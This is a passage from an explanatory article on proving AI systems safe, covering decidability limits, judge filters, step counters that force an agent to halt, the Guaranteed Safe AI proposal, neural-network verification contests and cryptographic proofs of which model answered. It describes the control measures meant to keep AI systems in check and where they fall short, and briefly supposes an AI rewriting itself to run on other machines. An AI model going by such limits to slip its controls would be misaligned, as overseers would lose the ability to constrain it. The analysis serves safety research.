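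They also recommend systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input. If its input has L bits, a program could check the output for each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs. Safety is then decidable, but the check would take far too long. Even for black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 121 digits.

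Their more practical proposal is a filter. A *judge* program looks at the network's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If it is not, the filter replaces it with one that the judge accepts. The filter works like the pump guard, so nobody has to verify the network.

An agent usually runs a network many times in a loop, and the loop may never end even if each run does. Melo and colleagues suggest using a counter to force the system into a final state after a limited number of steps, or making its reward fall over time so that by continuing it eventually loses more reward than it could gain. The second idea is weaker because it only gives the system a reason to stop, whereas a counter stops it whatever it is trying to do.

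A guarantee doesn't always require halting, since the pump guard can run for ever. Halting isn't enough either, because a program that wipes a disk also halts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may be unsafe and that checking it may take too long. They consider the judge the main difficulty, because somebody has to define acceptable outputs in a form that a program can test.

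Gumbau Mezquita replies that the problem remains even if AI is restricted to finite machines. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety condition, whether it holds on all finite machines. For any program, one can write a condition that fails on some finite machine exactly when the program halts, because a large enough finite machine can hold a complete record of the halting run. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI needs a guarantee for all finite machines because it might rewrite itself to run on any of them.

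Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, does not rule out proofs in particular cases. For example, we can prove that the pump guard blocks numbers above 100 on a correctly working machine of any size. If designers set a maximum size, there are only finitely many machines to consider, so the question becomes decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita's other reply is that even one finite system can be too complicated to check. Chess has finitely many positions, but nobody can go through them all. In the worst case, checking a finite system is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a serious objection to exhaustive checking, but it does not affect the filter, which only has to check one output at a time.

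### Guaranteed safe AI

The most detailed proposal for proving that AI is safe in the real world comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

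For the reservoir, the world model would describe the rain, pumps and valves, and the specification would require the water to stay below the rim. The verifier could check the whole controller or only the plan the controller proposes for the next day. The system would also monitor the weather and equipment for signs that the world model was wrong, and switch to a simple backup controller if it found any.

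Neither Rice's theorem nor Löb's is a major obstacle if the verifier checks each plan itself and rejects any it cannot prove safe. But neither theorem shows whether the world model is right.

Critics think the harder part is connecting a proof to the physical world. A proof is about mathematical objects, so it applies to the world only as far as the model it relies on is accurate. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for errors in the design of its landing computer. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, because a transistor could have failed, or the atmosphere or the ground could have differed from what they expected. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash either, although manufacturers would have good commercial reasons to provide them.

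One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI would have to show that the risk from a requested sequence was below a certain limit. Critics reply that nobody can predict from a new virus's genes exactly how it will affect people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was then possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and an infection may last for weeks.

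Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest guarantee, that a machine provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list. This would stop someone from ordering a listed virus, but it wouldn't establish that every other sequence is harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and one of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in every case. A proof that covers too narrow a range may not apply to what people actually do, but if the range is very wide, there may be no useful plan that is safe in every case.

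The model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has allowed for. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for one day and about 7% for thirty days. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but the proof does not show this.

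They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI might have an accurate model that no human can understand or check. An attacker also only needs to predict the results of one successful plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything the AI might do.

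Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down the model, because other people can then look for mistakes in it, but it does not show that the model is accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

### The largest networks with guarantees

Researchers have been proving facts about neural networks, mostly small ones, for years. A typical problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Many tools calculate upper and lower limits for each unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its value is between 1 and 4. If the limits for the last layer satisfy the condition, the network satisfies it for every input in the range. If the limits are too loose, the tool can split the range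 into smaller parts and try again.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the main contest for such tools. The organisers set 3,618 problems, and a tool could solve a problem by proving the condition or finding a counterexample. The networks included these:

| Network | Parameters | Condition to prove or refute |
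|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture's label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Image generator for driving scenes | 500,000–68 million | The distance to a car in the picture is close to the distance requested |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture's label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

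The table shows the problems the organisers set, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. Proofs certainly exist for networks with a few million parameters. A basic method could already prove the condition for some pictures on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the team that supplied those classifiers left those pictures out.

These guarantees are narrow. A proof about a picture of a cat covers only that picture and very similar ones. It does not show that the network recognises cats in general, or even that its label for this picture is right. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and are a simplified form of the networks used in language models.

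The drone problem shows the difficulty with world models on a small scale. Instead of the equations for the drone's motion, it uses a small neural network trained to approximate them, which is easier for the tools to handle. A proof would therefore show that the controller keeps the approximation stable. Whether the controller would also keep a real drone stable depends on how good the approximation is.

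A proof about a network may not even hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, which can change the result when an input is close to the boundary between two labels. The organisers had to specify the exact software for testing counterexamples so that everyone would get the same results.

AI is already helping to build these tools. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was written with Claude Code over two months. Its users have to trust that the code is right unless someone verifies it. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis and Zhang, 2026) does part of this for another tool, VeRAPAk. It proves that a model of the tool's central algorithm always finishes and works correctly, then uses tests to compare the model with the Python code.

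Large language models are much harder to verify, partly because they accept so many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and see its outputs may have to try every input to prove a claim about all of them. To avoid this, the verifier needs a compact description of the permitted inputs and a way to reason about many of them at once.

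Researchers have proved a different kind of claim about much larger models. A company that pays for access to a language model cannot normally tell whether the provider has secretly switched to a cheaper one. To show that it has not, the provider can attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the answer from the company's prompt. According to *Sable* (2026), earlier systems did this in less than fifteen minutes per answer for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, almost a hundred times the size of VGGNet16. The proof only establishes which computation the provider ran, so the answer may still be false or harmful.
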